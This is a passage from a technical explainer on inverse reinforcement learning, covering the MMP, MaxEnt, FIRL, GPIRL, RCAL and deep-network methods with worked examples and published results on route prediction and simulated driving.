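At the start, the planner chooses the shortcut because it is shorter. The subgradient is (0, 3) − (5, 0) = (−5, 3), so each update adds 0.4 to the road weight and subtracts 0.24 from the grass weight. After one update, the expert's route scores 0.72 higher than the shortcut, but the margin has to be 3, so the planner returns the shortcut again. After the second update, the difference is 3.44, so the planner chooses the road even with the bonus for grass, and the weights stop changing.

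With the regulariser, the weights would keep shrinking. The shortest weights that satisfy the margin are about (0.44, −0.26), which reward the robot for every road cell. A robot with those weights could drive back and forth on the road forever without reaching its goal. Ratliff and colleagues prevent this by requiring positive costs, which A* needs anyway. After each update, they move any weight that violates this constraint back to the limit. A designer can build in prior knowledge the same way, for instance by requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

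If the margin holds without slack on a map, a new planner given only the learned weights will take the expert's route, because every route with a positive loss scores lower. In effect, the reward passes the retraining test on that map. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm doesn't guarantee this for its last reward.

Ratliff and colleagues also analysed a version that receives maps one at a time, plans a route on each, and only then is shown the correct route. If a single w would satisfy the margin on all the maps, the bound on total loss grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of maps. Going from 100 to 10,000 maps raises the bound about 13-fold, so the bound on average loss per map falls. The guarantee doesn't require the maps to resemble each other, but it does require one reward that fits them all and an expert who keeps supplying corrections.

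### Routes over unseen terrain

The experiments used the version that trains on all examples together, with squared slack and A* as the planner. The researchers divided overhead maps into cells and allowed moves from each cell to any of its eight neighbours.

In the first experiment, all the features came from one satellite image. The researchers sorted its colours into five classes and added blurred copies of the resulting maps, so that a cell's features also reflected what was nearby. They then drew a single example route in one region and tested the learned weights in another. The planner followed roads in the new region when the example had kept to the road, and stayed among trees when the example had done so. The paper shows these results as pictures, without a score.

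The second experiment used laser range readings collected by helicopter, with features for elevation, reflectance, colour and local shape. In the held-out region, the planned route often matched the one the teacher wanted. Where it didn't, it still followed roads efficiently and avoided buildings and grass.

Two alternatives did worse on the same data. A classifier trained to predict the teacher's next step was right 70–85% of the time, but its routes matched the demonstrations poorly. Even at 85%, it would have only about a 4% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right if its errors were independent. For the other alternative, a person labelled areas as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned from the labels. Although that person had already seen MMP's cost maps and the resulting map looked right, the routes planned on it were significantly worse. Apparently, a cost map can rank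 the terrain sensibly and still lead the planner to take detours that are too long or too short, whereas MMP trains on the comparison between a detour and the more direct route.

These are fairly easy tests of environment transfer, because the held-out terrain came from the same survey as the training terrain, with the same sensors and kinds of ground. The road and tree examples show one set of features serving two different rewards, but people had designed those features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes early work as generally using a weighted sum of hand-selected features, with rewards that transfer between scenarios as long as both use the same features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) soon extended MMP to add new features as it trains, and lifelong IRL later shared features across tasks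 instead of sharing weights across maps.

### When no reward fits the expert

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues argued in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that MMP has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They said this happens often, either because people behave imperfectly or because the planner's model leaves out something that mattered to them.

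MMP handles imperfect experts with slack variables, which let it violate a few margin constraints at a penalty. Gammelli and colleagues explain that, with a suboptimal expert, step 2 of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may have only the trivial solution of zero weights and zero margin, whereas MMP can still return an informative reward.

How well this works depends on the mistakes. Suppose the driver in the example makes ten trips, seven by road and three over the grass, and MMP treats each trip as a separate example. When the driver took the grass, the road is the rival, with a loss of 5 because it has five cells the driver didn't visit. Let d be the road's score minus the shortcut's. The average slack is then

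0.7 × max(0, 3 − d) + 0.3 × max(0, 5 + d),

which is smallest at d = 3. With q = 1 and a weak regulariser, MMP therefore learns the same preference for the road that it would have learned from a driver who never left it, and treats the three other trips as errors.

If the trips are split evenly between road and grass, the average slack is 4 for every d between −5 and 3. The regulariser alone then determines the weights, giving w = (0, 0), so slack doesn't always rule out the trivial solution. Squaring the slack changes the result again. If six trips in ten go by road and all trips count equally, the best d is −0.2, so the planner always takes the grass even though the driver usually took the road. This happens because the loss is 5 for wrongly taking the road and only 3 for wrongly taking the grass. By choosing the loss function, a designer also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which of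 the driver's conflicting choices have more influence on the planner.

### Making mistakes part of the model

Maximum-entropy IRL, or MaxEnt, predicts a probability for each route instead of a single best route. Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues required the learner to match the expert's feature expectations, but many mixtures of routes can do that. From these they chose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This choice expresses no preference between routes beyond what the features require. In an environment without random transitions, it has the form

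P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where ζ is now a trajectory, f(ζ) holds its feature totals, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. Gammelli and colleagues describe MaxEnt as finding a distribution over reward functions, but in this formula the distribution is over trajectories and there is only one reward.

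The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

f̃ − Σζ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the expert's average feature totals minus the totals the model expects. The driver with seven road trips and three grass trips has averages of (3.5, 0.9). At w = (0, 0) the model gives each route a probability of one half and expects (2.5, 1.5), so the gradient is (1.0, −0.6), which raises the road weight and lowers the grass weight. Learning stops when the totals match. That happens when d = ln(7/3), about 0.85, and the model then predicts the road 70% of the time. With an even split it finds d = 0, which here correctly describes a driver with no preference between the two routes.

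This update closely resembles MMP's. Both move the weights towards the expert's features and away from those of an alternative, but MMP uses the single route that most violates the margin, while MaxEnt uses an average over all routes, weighted by probability. A real map has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the possible end states to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state. When transitions are random, the method needs an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on how the agent behaves.

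Because it matches feature totals, MaxEnt keeps Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee.

Under MaxEnt, demonstrations can reveal the scale of a reward, which an optimal expert's behaviour does not determine. Doubling the weights for the 70:30 driver makes the model predict the road on about 84% of trips, which no longer fits the data. The scale therefore measures how consistent the driver is. If a perfectly consistent driver takes the road on ten trips out of ten, a larger d always makes those trips more probable, so the weights grow without limit unless a penalty stops them. MMP avoids this problem and gives a margin of 3 for the same driver.

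The two methods therefore make different assumptions about mistakes. MMP doesn't model how they arise. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) describes it as assuming that the expert's policy is not very different from the optimal one, and MMP penalizes exceptions according to the designer's loss. It aims to mimic the behaviour, and Ratliff and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether a true reward exists. MaxEnt assumes that mistakes are random and become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. This suits a driver who sometimes misses a turn, but not one who always takes a slow road because he wrongly believes it is fast. In that case, the learned reward will favour whatever features the slow road has.

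### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network was the environment, and its more than 300,000 road segments were the states. Twenty-two features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The researchers trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. In each test, the model had to predict the route from the start and destination.

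They included a baseline that always predicts the fastest route, and a third IRL model in which the probability of each action depends on the value of the best route that follows it. This last model suffers from *label bias*. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the model splits its probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. MaxEnt compares complete routes and gives each a third.

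| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% |

MaxEnt's lead was statistically significant on both measures. On distance, its improvement over the fastest-route baseline was about twice MMP's. The researchers who proposed MaxEnt ran the comparison, and the data suited their objection because 25 drivers with different habits are unlikely to all be optimal under one shared reward. The comparison is only a mild test of transfer, since each destination makes a slightly different environment but the streets are the same in training and testing.

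Because MaxEnt gives probabilities, people can also use it to answer questions that they can't answer with MMP. The researchers used these probabilities to estimate, from the first part of a trip, which of five destinations the driver was heading for.

### Planning for the worst reward

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, took a different view of bad experts and tried to outperform them. They set up a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses the reward that makes the learner look worst beside the expert:

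v* = maxψ min_w w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

Here ψ is a mixture of policies, and the weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. v* is never below 0, because the learner can always match the expert. It is above 0 if some mixture beats the expert on every feature, and such a mixture is better whatever the true weights are. Syed, Bowling and Schapire compare v* to insurance against bad experts. They also turned the game into a single linear program, which ran up to 100 times faster in their tests.

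The method requires the designer to know each feature's sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used features that rewarded speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. One demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions a second. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm matched that collision rate exactly. Syed and Schapire's game-playing learner drove at medium speed and never crashed or left the road.

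The learner also drove at medium speed without crashing or leaving the road when it had no demonstrations. So with this demonstrator, the good behaviour probably came from the feature signs the designer supplied, and the demonstrations added little. A designer who is unsure of the signs can include each feature twice, once negated, but this forces v* to 0 and the learner goes back to copying. The method outputs a policy. The weights it produces along the way describe the worst case rather than estimate what the expert wants, so there is no inferred reward to carry to a new environment.

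### What recent work builds on

Two works from 2026 suggest that maximum entropy has become a more common starting point than maximum margin, though two works can't represent the whole field. Gammelli and colleagues' textbook still teaches Abbeel and Ng's method and MMP alongside MaxEnt, and recommends margin methods when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a version of MaxEnt as a standard baseline. It lists the conventional algorithms as MaxEnt and Bayesian IRL, which both assume a probabilistic model of behaviour.

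A probabilistic model can give each demonstrator a separate noise level, so that careless demonstrators count for less. Several researchers have extended MaxEnt and Bayesian IRL in this way. This is useful when the data come from robot operators of mixed ability, or from the many human raters whose judgements train a language model.

The same 2026 paper argues against relying on such models because fitting them by likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, even if an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The researchers prove that this error can persist even when the demonstrations determine the right rewards as closely as one likes. In the datasets they construct, the truly optimal policy still scores a fixed amount below the best policy under the MaxEnt baseline's learned reward.

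Their alternative resembles MMP's slack, except that the user sets the allowance in advance by declaring the most reward each demonstrator could be losing compared with an optimal policy. The algorithm keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits, so an additional demonstrator can only narrow the set. The researchers report better results than the baselines in grid worlds and in fine-tuning a language model. The set still includes a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, so the algorithm needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. It also discards the true reward if a demonstrator is losing more than the user declared.

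## How are new reward features built from one task?

MMP and MaxEnt both learn weights for features supplied by a designer. If the expert's reward depends on a combination of features that isn't on the designer's list, no weights can express it. Between 2006 and 2015, researchers developed several methods that build the missing features from demonstrations of a single task. They also tested many of the resulting rewards on new maps and roads, which provides some evidence about transfer.

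### Fast and near a police car

Suppose a driver speeds on an open road but slows down near police cars. The designer has supplied two binary features that indicate whether the car is fast and whether a police car is near.

| Situation | Reward from weights | A reward that fits the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, no police | w_fast | 1 |
| Slow, police near | w_police | 0 |
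| Fast, police near | w_fast + w_police | −1 |

Driving fast earns w_fast more than driving slowly, both on the open road and near a police car, because w_police counts at either speed. To match the driver's behaviour, this difference would have to be positive on the open road and negative near the police, so no pair of weights fits. A penalty for being near the police makes the problem worse, because driving past faster reduces the total penalty.

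A third feature, equal to 1 when the car is both fast and near a police car, solves the problem. The weights 1, 0 and −2 then give exactly the rewards in the last column.

The methods below try to find the few combinations of features that matter, so that the designer doesn't have to supply every combination in advance. A hundred yes-or-no features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Nearly all of them would be irrelevant, and a handful of demonstrations can't rule them all out.

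### Training a classifier on the planner's mistakes

Ratliff and colleagues called the weighted sum of fixed features arguably the most restrictive assumption in MMP, and found that choosing the features well took a lot of effort. Their extension, MMPBoost, starts from base features such as the brightness of each cell in an aerial photograph. It works with costs, which are negative rewards, and repeats five steps:

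1. Fit the weights of the current features with MMP.
2. Run the loss-augmented planner on each map to find the strongest rival route.
3. Label every cell on the rival route +1 and every cell on the expert's route −1.
4. Train a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict these labels from the base features.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, add its output to the list as a new feature, and return to step 1.

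If the current features can express the expert's preferences, the rival route is close to the expert's and the classifier has little to distinguish. If they can't, the two routes differ, and the classifier is trained to tell them apart by a property of the terrain. Giving this new feature a positive weight raises the cost of the rival route and lowers the cost of the expert's. The name comes from *boosting*, a general technique for adding up many simple predictors, each trained on what the earlier ones got wrong.

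Suppose a photograph shows a road of medium brightness, 0.5, between dark woods at 0.2 and pale fields at 0.8. The expert drives along 6 road cells, while the straight line to the goal crosses 2 cells of wood and 2 of field. If the only features are brightness and a constant, a cell costs a + b × brightness. The road costs 6(a + 0.5b) and the straight line costs 4(a + 0.5b), because the woods and fields also average 0.5. As long as costs are positive, the straight line always costs a third less.

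A decision tree can check whether the brightness is between 0.35 and 0.65 and output −1 for road and +1 for everything else. If every cell has a base cost of 1 and the new feature has a weight of 0.6, each road cell costs 0.4 and every other cell costs 1.6. The road route then costs 2.4 in total and the straight line costs 6.4. The difference of 4 just meets the margin, which is 1 for each of the 4 cells off the expert's route.

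Ratliff and colleagues ran into nearly the same problem with a real photograph. The base features were a greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. On a region held out from training, linear MMP's best cost map was nearly uniform, so the planner drew a straight line from start to goal. MMPBoost, using trees with 10 leaves, did significantly better. The first feature it built was largely a road detector, although the training data had no road labels. MMPBoost also beat linear MMP even when linear MMP was given extra features that people had engineered for this kind of image.

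In another test, an operator drove a large robot by remote control over several kilometres of rough ground. The researchers divided the drive into 301 short examples, each covering the 10 metres around the robot, and started MMPBoost from the feature maps of the robot's existing navigation system. Engineers had tuned that system over weeks of field tests, but after a few rounds MMPBoost had a clearly lower average loss. In one case, the engineered system would have left a narrow path and cut through dense woods, while the learned costs kept the robot on the path, as the operator had done. Ratliff and colleagues report the loss on the 301 examples and describe no held-out set, so this is stronger evidence of a better fit than of transfer.

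The evidence of transfer is stronger in their experiments with legged robots, where the expert was a slow planning program that worked out every footstep over random terrain. MMPBoost learned costs that let a simple two-dimensional planner reproduce the path of the robot's body, and the simple planner's estimates then guided the slow one. On 90 held-out examples with a two-legged robot, planning was faster every time with the learned guide than with a hand-engineered one. With the hand-engineered guide, the slow planner searched about 20 times as many possibilities on average, for plans of about the same quality.

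All of this is environment transfer. A road detector also looks like a good candidate for feature transfer, because a second teacher who wanted to stay hidden among the trees could use the same detector with the opposite weight. Ratliff and colleagues did not try this.

### Steps in the space of cost functions

MMPBoost can also be understood as gradient descent on the cost map itself. If each cell's cost could change freely, the fastest way to reduce the MMP objective would be to lower the cost of every cell on the expert's route and raise the cost of every cell on the rival's route. But editing individual cells would only memorise the training maps and would not provide costs for a new one. The classifier replaces these edits with a function of the base features that points in roughly the same direction and has a value for any cell on any map. This is called a *functional gradient* step.

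LEARCH, short for Learning to Search, is a more general framework that Ratliff and others published in 2009. Hengel (2020), in *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic*, sets out a linear version and one that uses a neural network. Both collect the same +1 and −1 labels as MMPBoost and fit a function h to them. In the neural version, the algorithm then multiplies each cell's cost instead of adding a feature and refitting the weights:

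c(s) ← c(s) × exp(α h(s)),

where α is the step size. If α is 0.5 and a cell costs 1, an output of +1 raises its cost to about 1.65 and an output of −1 lowers it to about 0.61. However many steps follow, the cost never reaches 0. MMP needed a separate correction after each update to keep costs positive for the route planner, and this update doesn't.

The function h can be a linear regression, a tree or a neural network, so the designer can match it to the data. In a master's thesis, Hengel found that LEARCH needed fewer demonstrations than MaxEnt or a hybrid of the two on maps with known costs. The maps were small and simulated, so the ranking may not hold on real roads.

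### Features taken from an inferred reward

MMPBoost learns its features from the cells on the expert's route and those on the rival's. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead inferred a reward for the whole environment and built features that summarise it. Their algorithm, FIRL, takes a large collection of *component features*, such as "the car is in the right lane" or "a police car is within two lengths". It starts with no reward features and alternates between two steps.

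The *optimisation step* looks for a reward R under which the expert's demonstrated actions are optimal. Many rewards meet this condition, and FIRL picks the one that the current features can approximate most closely. In symbols, it minimises

Σₛ (R(s) − R_Φ(s))²,

where R_Φ is the best approximation to R that a weighted sum of the current features can give. Wherever the current features can explain the demonstrations, R stays close to them. Where they can't, R has to depart from them, which shows that the features are too coarse there.

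The *fitting step* then grows a regression tree that predicts R from the component features. The tree sorts states through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a single value for all states in the same final group, or leaf. Each leaf becomes a reward feature, equal to 1 for the states in it and 0 elsewhere. A state must meet every condition on the path to a leaf, so each feature is a logical conjunction like "fast and near a police car".

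A road with four stretches, three clear and one with a police car, illustrates both steps. The driver goes fast on the clear stretches and slow on the one with the police car. Suppose that only immediate reward counts and that the driver's choice on each stretch must earn 1 more than the alternative. With no features yet, the closest approximation is one constant reward for everything. The reward that meets the requirement and departs least from this constant gives 0.5 to each of the driver's choices and −0.5 to each alternative.

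| | Clear (three stretches) | Police near (one stretch) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The tree first splits on whether the car is fast, because the two speeds have different average rewards. Splitting on police first would give two groups that both average 0. Within each speed, a split on police then separates 0.5 from −0.5. The four leaves match the reward exactly, so the next round changes nothing. One of the leaves is the missing feature from the start of this section.

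The tree learns features from the inferred reward, since it is fitted to reward values and never to the expert's route. It groups states with similar inferred rewards into one feature, even if the expert visited only some of them. The drawback is that in states that don't affect the expert's choices, R takes the value predicted from the current features, so the tree is partly fitted to the previous round's estimates.

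The example also shows how a feature can fit perfectly on one road and fail on another. If a motorcycle happens to be parked beside the police car, testing for motorcycles separates the rewards just as well as testing for police, and no data from this road can show which test is right. If the learned feature tests for motorcycles, a driver following the reward on another road would slow down for motorcycles and speed past the police. According to Levine and colleagues, the features allow a user to transfer the reward to any new environment where the component features are well defined, but this ensures only that the reward has a value there, and that value may be wrong.

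### A highway with many irrelevant features

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" expert drives fast but does not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast except near police cars. The algorithms received many component features that were irrelevant to both driving styles. The researchers compared FIRL with MMP, MMPBoost and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They also made two variants of MMPBoost that start with a single feature and can add others only through the trees. MMPBoost (S) started with a feature for the lowest speed, which they knew was relevant, and MMPBoost (L) started with a feature for the middle lane.

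The table gives the share of the expert's actions that each policy predicted wrongly, the distance between its feature expectations and the expert's, and its average speed.

| Algorithm | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 | 0% | 0 | 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.38 |
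| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.54 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.50 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.80 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.06 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.05 |

FIRL scored better on the first two measures for both experts, but the share of wrong actions understates the difference. On the lawful task, MMP was wrong only about four percentage points more often than FIRL, yet it drove a short distance, slowed to speed 1 and stayed at that speed. The feature expectations show the difference better, since MMP's were more than four times as far from the expert's as FIRL's were.

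MMPBoost (S) matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but videos of its policies show the lawful version sometimes speeding in the right lane and the outlaw version often speeding near police cars. It had learned to drive fast but not when to slow down, so a policy can match the expert's average speed without matching its behavior. The videos of FIRL, MMP, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm use a stretch of highway that was not in the training data, so the comparison includes some transfer to a new environment, though only qualitatively.

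Ordinary MMPBoost did no better than MMP here, although it had done much better on the aerial photographs, which had only seven base features, all derived from the same image. Levine and colleagues blame the irrelevant features in this test. MMPBoost has no mechanism for discarding them, and it fits its trees only to the states on two routes, where an irrelevant feature can easily differ by chance. FIRL fits its tree to rewards over the whole state space, so a chance difference along one route matters less. Levine and colleagues designed both FIRL and this test, and they chose a test with many irrelevant features, but they did try to help MMPBoost by giving it a relevant feature to start from.

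Choosing a single tree is risky when there is little data. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still used conjunctions but inferred the set of features together with the reward, using Bayesian methods.

### Rewards that vary smoothly

FIRL requires demonstrations that are optimal under some reward. If the outlaw once speeds past a police car by mistake, the reward has to make that action optimal too, and the tree may need an extra leaf to separate the mistake from the times he slowed down. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) replaced this requirement with the MaxEnt model, under which mistakes are less probable but still possible. They also replaced the tree with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend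 to have similar outputs.

Here the inputs are the feature values of a state and the output is its reward. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states, which says how strongly one reward predicts the other:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ Σₖ Λₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²).

The number xᵢₖ is feature k in state i, β sets how much rewards vary overall, and Λₖ is a relevance weight that the algorithm learns for each feature. Suppose β is 1, the distance to the nearest police car has a relevance of 1, and the distance to the nearest motorcycle has a relevance of 0. Two states that differ by one cell in their distance from the police then have a covariance of about 0.61. If they differ by three cells, the covariance is about 0.01, so their rewards are almost independent. States that differ only in their distance from the motorcycle must have equal rewards, because that feature has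 a relevance of 0.

Storing a separate unknown reward for every state would be slow, so the algorithm learns rewards u only at a smaller set of *inducing points*. Levine and colleagues used the feature values of all states in the demonstrations, plus some random states. The kernel fills in the rest:

r = K_{r,u} K_{u,u}⁻¹ u,

where K_{u,u} holds the covariances among the inducing points and K_{r,u} those between all states and the inducing points. The same formula gives rewards in a new environment, because it needs only the feature values of the new states.

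The algorithm, GPIRL, chooses the rewards u, the relevance weights and β together. It maximises the log-probability of the demonstrations under MaxEnt plus the log-probability of the reward under the Gaussian process, which is higher for simpler functions. A further penalty pushes irrelevant weights towards 0. The objective can have several local peaks, so the researchers restarted the search from a few random points.

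One experiment compared GPIRL with FIRL and MaxEnt in *Objectworld*, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of its actions move it in a random direction. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 steps of an object of colour 1 and within 2 steps of an object of colour 2. It is negative in cells near colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere. The other colours don't affect the reward. If there is one feature for being near colour 1 and one for being near colour 2, no linear combination of them can represent this reward. The reason is the same as on the road with police, because colour 2 has to change the reward near colour 1 and nowhere else.

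The researchers planned with each learned reward and measured how much less true reward the resulting policy earned than the optimal one. They did this on the training grid and on four new grids with the objects in other places, and repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps each, GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward, even as the number of distractor colours grew. FIRL and MaxEnt improved with more demonstrations, but GPIRL consistently beat them.

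Levine and colleagues attributed FIRL's weaker results to the demonstrations, which they had drawn from a noisy policy. MaxEnt did worse than GPIRL because it could not represent the reward. GPIRL used smooth functions, but it also had a model of mistakes that matched how the researchers had generated the data, so the test doesn't show that smooth functions transfer better than conjunctions in general.

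Levine and colleagues also recorded people driving on the simulated highway, which removes this advantage. The drivers were supposed to go fast but slow down near police vehicles. They report that GPIRL's reward correctly penalised speeding near the police, while FIRL and MaxEnt did not capture this relationship accurately. In tests on other highways with synthetic drivers, the older methods got worse, which Levine and colleagues attribute to rewards built on the wrong features. A policy can do well on one road by slowing down for something that happens to be near the police car, like the motorcycle in the earlier example.

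GPIRL stores what it learns about features in its relevance weights and inducing points, and doesn't produce a list of new features. To transfer features, one could keep the weights and infer new rewards at the points, but Levine and colleagues transferred only complete rewards.

### Learning without repeated planning

Every method so far must solve a new planning problem each time the reward changes, which can be slow and requires a model of the environment. Classifiers that predict the expert's action in each state avoid the planning, but they treat each state as a separate example and ignore where actions lead. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) introduces RCAL, a compromise that uses recorded transitions to connect the states.

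RCAL learns a score q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. As in MMP, the expert's choice has to win by a margin, but the margin now applies to single actions instead of whole routes. The new part treats the scores as action values, meaning the total reward an optimal agent would collect after taking action a in state s. If the scores are action values, they imply a reward for each recorded move from s to s′:

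R̂ = q(s, a) − γ max q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. RCAL adds λ times the average size of R̂ to the classification loss. It therefore prefers scores that would follow from a reward that is 0 almost everywhere.

The six-cell grid shows what this penalty does. A plain classifier could score every correct move 1 and every other move 0. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward for a move between two ordinary cells is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the move is correct and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 if it is wrong, so nearly every move seems to carry a reward. With the true action values, going right is worth 0.81 from A and 0.9 from B, so the implied reward for moving from A to B is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, and the only reward left is the one in G.

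To avoid choosing features, Piot and colleagues built the scores by boosting. In each round they trained a small classification tree on a weighted set of state-action pairs and added it to the total. The penalty makes the objective non-convex, so boosting may not reach the best solution.

On a simulated three-lane highway, the researchers compared RCAL with boosted classification, which is RCAL without the penalty, and with two IRL methods that learn from samples. When only the expert's driving was available, RCAL did best, and the planner that turned the IRL methods' rewards into policies failed to converge. The researchers then added 100 short drives by an agent that acted at random. With this data, SCIRL, one of the IRL methods, matched RCAL but needed longer demonstrations to do so. RCAL used 30 trees and SCIRL used 3,645 features, but these numbers aren't directly comparable because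 a single tree can contain many splits.

They repeated the comparison on 100 randomly generated environments with sparse rewards. RCAL again did best, and about 10 trees were enough for good results. These environments suited RCAL's penalty, which assumes a sparse reward.

RCAL's trees are less promising for transfer than FIRL's features, even though Piot and colleagues describe them as features the algorithm finds automatically. The trees help to predict action values, which depend on the layout, so a wall between A and B would make them wrong, as it made the state-action table of shaped rewards wrong. All the tests scored the agent in the environment where the demonstrations came from.

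### What neural networks changed

People still had to choose the base features for these methods, such as the brightness of a cell or the distance to the nearest police car. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, whose inner layers can form combinations without a separate step for building features. The training signal is

(expert's visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ,

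summed over all states, where θ stands for the network's parameters and r(s) for the reward it gives to state s. The factor in brackets says whether each state's reward should go up or down, and backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, turns it into changes to the parameters. LEARCH uses nearly the same signal, with MMP's single rival route in place of MaxEnt's average.

In Objectworld, the network matched GPIRL on training and new grids but needed more demonstrations. The demonstrations included 30% random actions. With many distractor colours, the network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL.

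The network did better than earlier methods in *Binaryworld*, where every cell is red or blue and the reward depends on how many of the nine cells in a 3-by-3 block are blue. Four blue cells earn a positive reward, five earn a negative one, and any other number earns 0. The colour of any single cell is therefore a poor guide to the reward. A conjunction has to specify the colour of all nine cells, and the researchers calculate that Choi and Kim's method would need 512 conjunctions to cover every pattern. GPIRL also struggled, because its kernel treats two blocks that differ in one cell as similar, even though they can have opposite rewards. The network learned the pattern and applied it to new grids.

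The researchers then replaced the prepared features with raw input that showed only which object, if any, was in each cell. The network used filters covering 3-by-3 blocks and had to compute distances and counts from this input. With enough demonstrations, it performed nearly as well as the version with prepared features. It could not have done better, because the true reward in both worlds was computed directly from those features. A network could help more with camera images, where hand-made features may leave out something important.

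The experimental rankings of MMPBoost, FIRL, GPIRL and RCAL are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the experiments used small grids and simulated roads, and later IRL methods commonly use neural networks to compute rewards from raw states or images. The older results about irrelevant features still matter because a flexible network can represent many rewards that explain the same demonstrations, so it needs more data, and more varied data, to find the right one.

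A network's features are also harder to inspect than FIRL's. If FIRL learns "fast and near a motorcycle" when it should have learned "fast and near a police car", a designer can read the conjunction, notice the error and correct it. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) criticises neural rewards as less transparent and hard to amend, and proposes automatically selecting a small set of relevant state features for continuous control tasks.

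Neither a tree nor a network is likely to learn features that the demonstrated task doesn't require. If every demonstration in the six-cell grid goes from A to B to G, and the algorithm works from camera images, it can explain the behaviour with a detector for the goal alone. The training signal doesn't require the algorithm to distinguish mud from dry ground, which the potter's agent will need to do when it fetches clay.

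## How is a shared set of features learned from several inferred rewards?

Features learned from several tasks have to account for the behaviour in all of them, so they may need to capture distinctions that a single task wouldn't require. If one demonstrator in the six-cell grid goes to G and another fetches clay from D, a goal detector alone can't account for both. Several tasks can also show which base features belong together, because demonstrators who value one of them tend to value the others too.

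The general procedure is a loop:

1. Infer a reward for each task from its own demonstrations.
2. Find a small *basis*, a set of weight vectors whose weighted sums come close to all the inferred rewards.
3. Infer each reward again, this time favouring rewards that the basis can express.
4. Return to step 2 until the basis stops changing.

FIRL alternates between inferring a reward and building features in a similar way, but for a single task.

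In symbols, the weights for task i are wᵢ = L sᵢ. If there are d base features and k basis vectors, L is a matrix with d rows and k columns, which all the tasks share, and sᵢ is a list of k coefficients that belongs to task i. In a state x, the reward is

wᵢ·φ(x) = (L sᵢ)·φ(x) = sᵢ·(Lᵀφ(x)),

so the k entries of Lᵀφ(x) act as new reward features and the coefficients sᵢ are their weights. Feature transfer then means keeping L fixed and inferring only the coefficients for a new task.

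Step 3 cannot be limited to weighted sums of the current columns of L, because every new reward would then fit the old basis exactly and step 2 would have nothing to correct. An algorithm can avoid this by letting a reward depart from the basis where that fits the demonstrations better, or by adjusting L directly to the demonstrations.

### Two coefficients instead of four

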